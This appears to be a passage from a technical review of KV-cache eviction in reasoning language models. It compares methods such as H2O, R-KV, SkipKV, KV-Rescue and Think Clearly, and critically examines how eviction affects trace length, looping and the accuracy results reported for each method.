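The way the software numbers tokens can also cause loops. After eviction, it can keep the remaining tokens at their original positions or renumber them to close the gaps. With H2O and 512 entries, all 100 Llama-8B traces ran to the limit after renumbering, and accuracy was 1%. With the original positions, 38 ran to the limit and accuracy was 61%. A loop after eviction therefore doesn't prove that the model needed the discarded tokens.

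### Working out a lost result again

A model may have needed a discarded token even if its accuracy stays the same. It may have written extra text to work out the lost result again.

Here is an example with invented numbers. With the full cache, a model writes 4,000 tokens on each of 10 problems and solves 8. After eviction it still solves 8, but on 5 of the problems it writes 1,200 extra tokens to work out a lost result again. The average trace grows 15%, to 4,600 tokens, while accuracy stays at 80%. With a limit of 5,000 tokens, the five longer traces would not finish, because each needs 5,200. If four of those would have been correct, accuracy drops to 40%.

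The same eviction looks harmless in one set-up and disastrous in the other, so a study has to report trace length and the limit along with accuracy. For instance, the 4,096-token window of Muennighoff and colleagues seems to barely reduce accuracy on AIME 2025, but the model generates extra tokens.

Average length can mislead too, because a few loops raise it as much as a lot of repeated work does. In another run by Kolawole and Smith, Llama-8B with 512 entries averaged 4,062 tokens on 100 problems, and 37% of its traces reached the 8,192-token limit. A control without eviction averaged 3,056 tokens, with 14% at the limit. The traces that finished averaged about 1,640 tokens with eviction and 2,220 without it, so loops account for the whole increase here. The finished traces show no sign of repeated work, though they may again come from easier problems.

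In *SkipKV*, Tian, Azizi and colleagues (2026) argue more specifically that traces get longer because rules such as R-KV keep fragments of results, which lead the model to check its work repeatedly. In their example, a model simplifying (1 + 2i)6 − 3i checks its answer, 6 + 9i, eight times and writes 1,517 tokens in total. R-KV had kept pieces such as ", 9" from "(6, 9)". But models with a full cache also check easy answers many times, and Tian and colleagues didn't test whether restoring the missing pieces stops the checking.

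The SkipKV paper also reports that token scores become unstable when the software handles several problems at once. The software pads shorter prompts to the length of the longest, and the padding uses up cache entries and may distort attention. With a budget of 768 entries on MATH-500, an average of 630 were left for real tokens. Grouping prompts of similar length raised this to 759, and Qwen-7B's accuracy under SkipKV rose from 77.8% to 83.4%. These results show that padding lowered accuracy, but they don't measure how stable the scores are.

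SkipKV first evicts sentences that nearly duplicate a later one. It also groups prompts by length and adjusts the model's internal states to favor calculation over checking. SEAL, an earlier method, makes a similar adjustment without evicting anything. These are the results for the distilled Qwen-14B on AIME 2024.

| Method | Cache memory (GB) | Accuracy (%) | Problems solved, of 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
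| Full cache | 18.5 | 60.0 | 18 |
| SEAL | 18.0 | 56.7 | 17 |
| H2O | 7.5 | 46.7 | 14 |
| R-KV | 5.6 | 53.3 | 16 |
| SkipKV | 2.8 | 60.0 | 18 |

SkipKV's traces were 22% shorter than R-KV's, and its cache held about 15% of an average full-cache trace. It solved only two more problems than R-KV.

Tests of SkipKV's individual parts give only modest support to the idea that fragments cause longer traces. On the same test, the distilled Qwen-7B averaged 11,132 tokens with the full cache and 12,109 under R-KV with 3,072 entries. Evicting whole sentences reduced the R-KV average by 6%, to 11,342. With 4,096 entries, the same change made traces 4% longer. At 3,072 entries, the adjustment to internal states brought the average down to 10,101 tokens, and grouping prompts brought it down to 8,593.

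### Adding a model that can read everything

If eviction lowers accuracy by hiding information, a second model that can still see that information should help. Cheong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *KV-Rescue*, tested this with Qwen2.5-Math models of 7 and 72 billion parameters and a helper with 1.5 billion. They build a solution one step at a time:

1. The large model, which has an evicted cache, proposes the next step. The helper, which has the full cache, proposes one too.
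2. A separate model trained to grade reasoning steps picks the best proposal.
3. Both models add the chosen step to their caches, and the software cuts the large model's cache back to its budget.

In some runs, each model makes eight proposals per step. The software also stops a proposal from the large model early if it becomes repetitive or incoherent.

The large model's cache held 64 entries chosen by R-KV and the newest 128 tokens. With eight proposals per step, the 7B model scored 84.0% on MATH-500 with the full cache and 52.8% with the reduced one. The helper raised the score to 82.2%, recovering 94% of the lost accuracy. It recovered an average of 87% across five mathematics benchmarks, both model sizes, and runs with one or eight proposals.

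Cheong and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from missing information. After eviction, the model's own eight proposals per step weren't enough, presumably because they all came from the same incomplete cache. But the helper can also solve many of these problems itself, and it supplied about a third of the steps in the MATH-500 run.

The model may also lose part of the question rather than part of its reasoning. R-KV doesn't protect the prompt, and 64 entries are too few to hold a long one. In the example from *KV-Rescue*, the model with evicted entries loses track of which quantity the problem asks for, while the helper keeps track of it but makes a mistake in the derivation. Protecting the prompt might therefore recover much of the loss without a helper, but Cheong and colleagues didn't test this.

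Loops seem to explain less of the loss here than in Kolawole and Smith's experiments. Runaway solutions (wrong ones with at least 256 steps) rose from 2.4% with the full cache to 13.4% with eviction. This increase accounts for at most about a third of the 31-point drop in accuracy. Steps end at blank lines, so the count can miss loops that contain none. But the average solution grew only from 673 to 960 tokens, so there can't have been very many long ones. The cache here was also much smaller than in Kolawole and Smith's experiments, and these models write short solutions instead of long reasoning traces.

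### Models that learn from text without its endings

A model trained on shortened text can also fail to stop, even though nothing is missing from its cache. Yuan and colleagues trained models on text shortened by TokenSkip's scorer, and those models often looped. When the scorer kept half of the training text, Qwen2.5-14B's average trace on GPQA-Diamond grew from 12,000 tokens to 19,121, while accuracy fell from 51.5% to 31.8%.

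Yuan and colleagues say that most responses reach the limit of 32,768 tokens, but that can't be true for this model on MATH-500. Its responses there averaged 9,824 tokens, so at most 30% of them could have reached the limit.

They blame the loss of words that end a line of reasoning, but they didn't test this by putting those words back. Deletion doesn't always have this effect. After training on the 58% of the text that their own method kept, the same model averaged 3,196 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 23,041 after training on the full text. This model learned to stop, but its low accuracy suggests that it stopped too early.

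### When removal raises accuracy

Removing parts of a trace can also appear to help. Choi, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Think Clearly*, report that the distilled Qwen-7B's accuracy on AMC 2023 rose from 75.0% to 82.5% when they evicted steps that seemed unimportant. Their method interrupts the model every 200 tokens:

1. The software inserts a short text saying that time is up and that the model should now summarize, followed by the marker that ends the reasoning.
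2. It measures how much attention this marker gives to each earlier token of the trace.
3. It divides the trace into steps at words such as "Wait", "So" and "Alternatively", and averages the attention within each step.
4. It evicts a fixed number of tokens, starting with the steps that get the least attention.
5. It deletes the inserted text, and the model continues its reasoning without writing the summary.

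AMC 2023 has 40 problems, so the score rose from 30 correct answers to 33. Choi and colleagues used a single random seed. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) ran nine models with 20 seeds each and found that scores on this test can vary by up to 13 points between seeds.

Even if those three problems were the only ones whose outcome changed, all three would change in the same direction by chance a quarter of the time. More problems probably changed outcome. When RaaS was compared with the full cache on Llama-8B, 84 of 495 problems changed outcome with no overall gain or loss. At that rate, about 7 of 40 problems would change, and a net gain or loss of three would be ordinary.

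Chance is a less convincing explanation for the results as a whole. Choi and colleagues tested two main models on six sets of mathematics problems, and pruning improved 11 of the 12 scores and left the other unchanged. But the gains on MATH-500, where a single run is much more reliable, were only 0.2 points for Qwen-7B and 2.8 for Llama-8B. The interval between prunings also differs by model, and Choi and colleagues don't explain how they chose it. If they chose it using these same tests, the reported gains would overstate how much pruning helps.

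Choi and colleagues think that abandoned and repetitive steps distract the model, and they found that attention is more scattered in incorrect traces. Tian and colleagues found that 79% of sentences in the distilled Qwen-7B's incorrect AIME 2024 traces were near-duplicates, compared with 51% in correct ones. But a hard problem can cause both repetition and a wrong answer, so neither finding shows that repetition caused the wrong answers.

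Qwen-7B solved 18 of the 60 problems in AIME 2024 and 2025 with the full cache, 21 with random eviction as a control, and 25 with the method from *Think Clearly*. The difference between 21 and 25 is weak evidence that it matters which steps are removed. Part of the gain over the full cache may come from removing any tokens at all, or from chance.

The length limit is another possible explanation. All of these traces had to end within 8,192 tokens, and Qwen-7B's full-cache traces on AIME averaged about 7,100, so many of them probably reached the limit. Pruning could raise accuracy by helping a model finish sooner, even if the discarded steps weren't distracting. With its full cache, the distilled 1.5B model reached the limit on every AIME problem and solved none. Yu, Nakanishi and Cheng measured 15% accuracy for the same model on AIME 2024 with half the limit, so something else was probably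 wrong with this baseline.

Other results don't fit the length explanation. On AIME 2025, Llama-8B's average cache grew from 7,088 entries to 7,375 with pruning, so its traces must have become longer. Its accuracy still rose from 13.3% to 23.3%, or from four problems to seven. Choi and colleagues report the size of the cache but not the length of the traces or how many reached the limit. Repeating the comparison with several seeds and a limit of 32,768 tokens would show how much of the gain remains.
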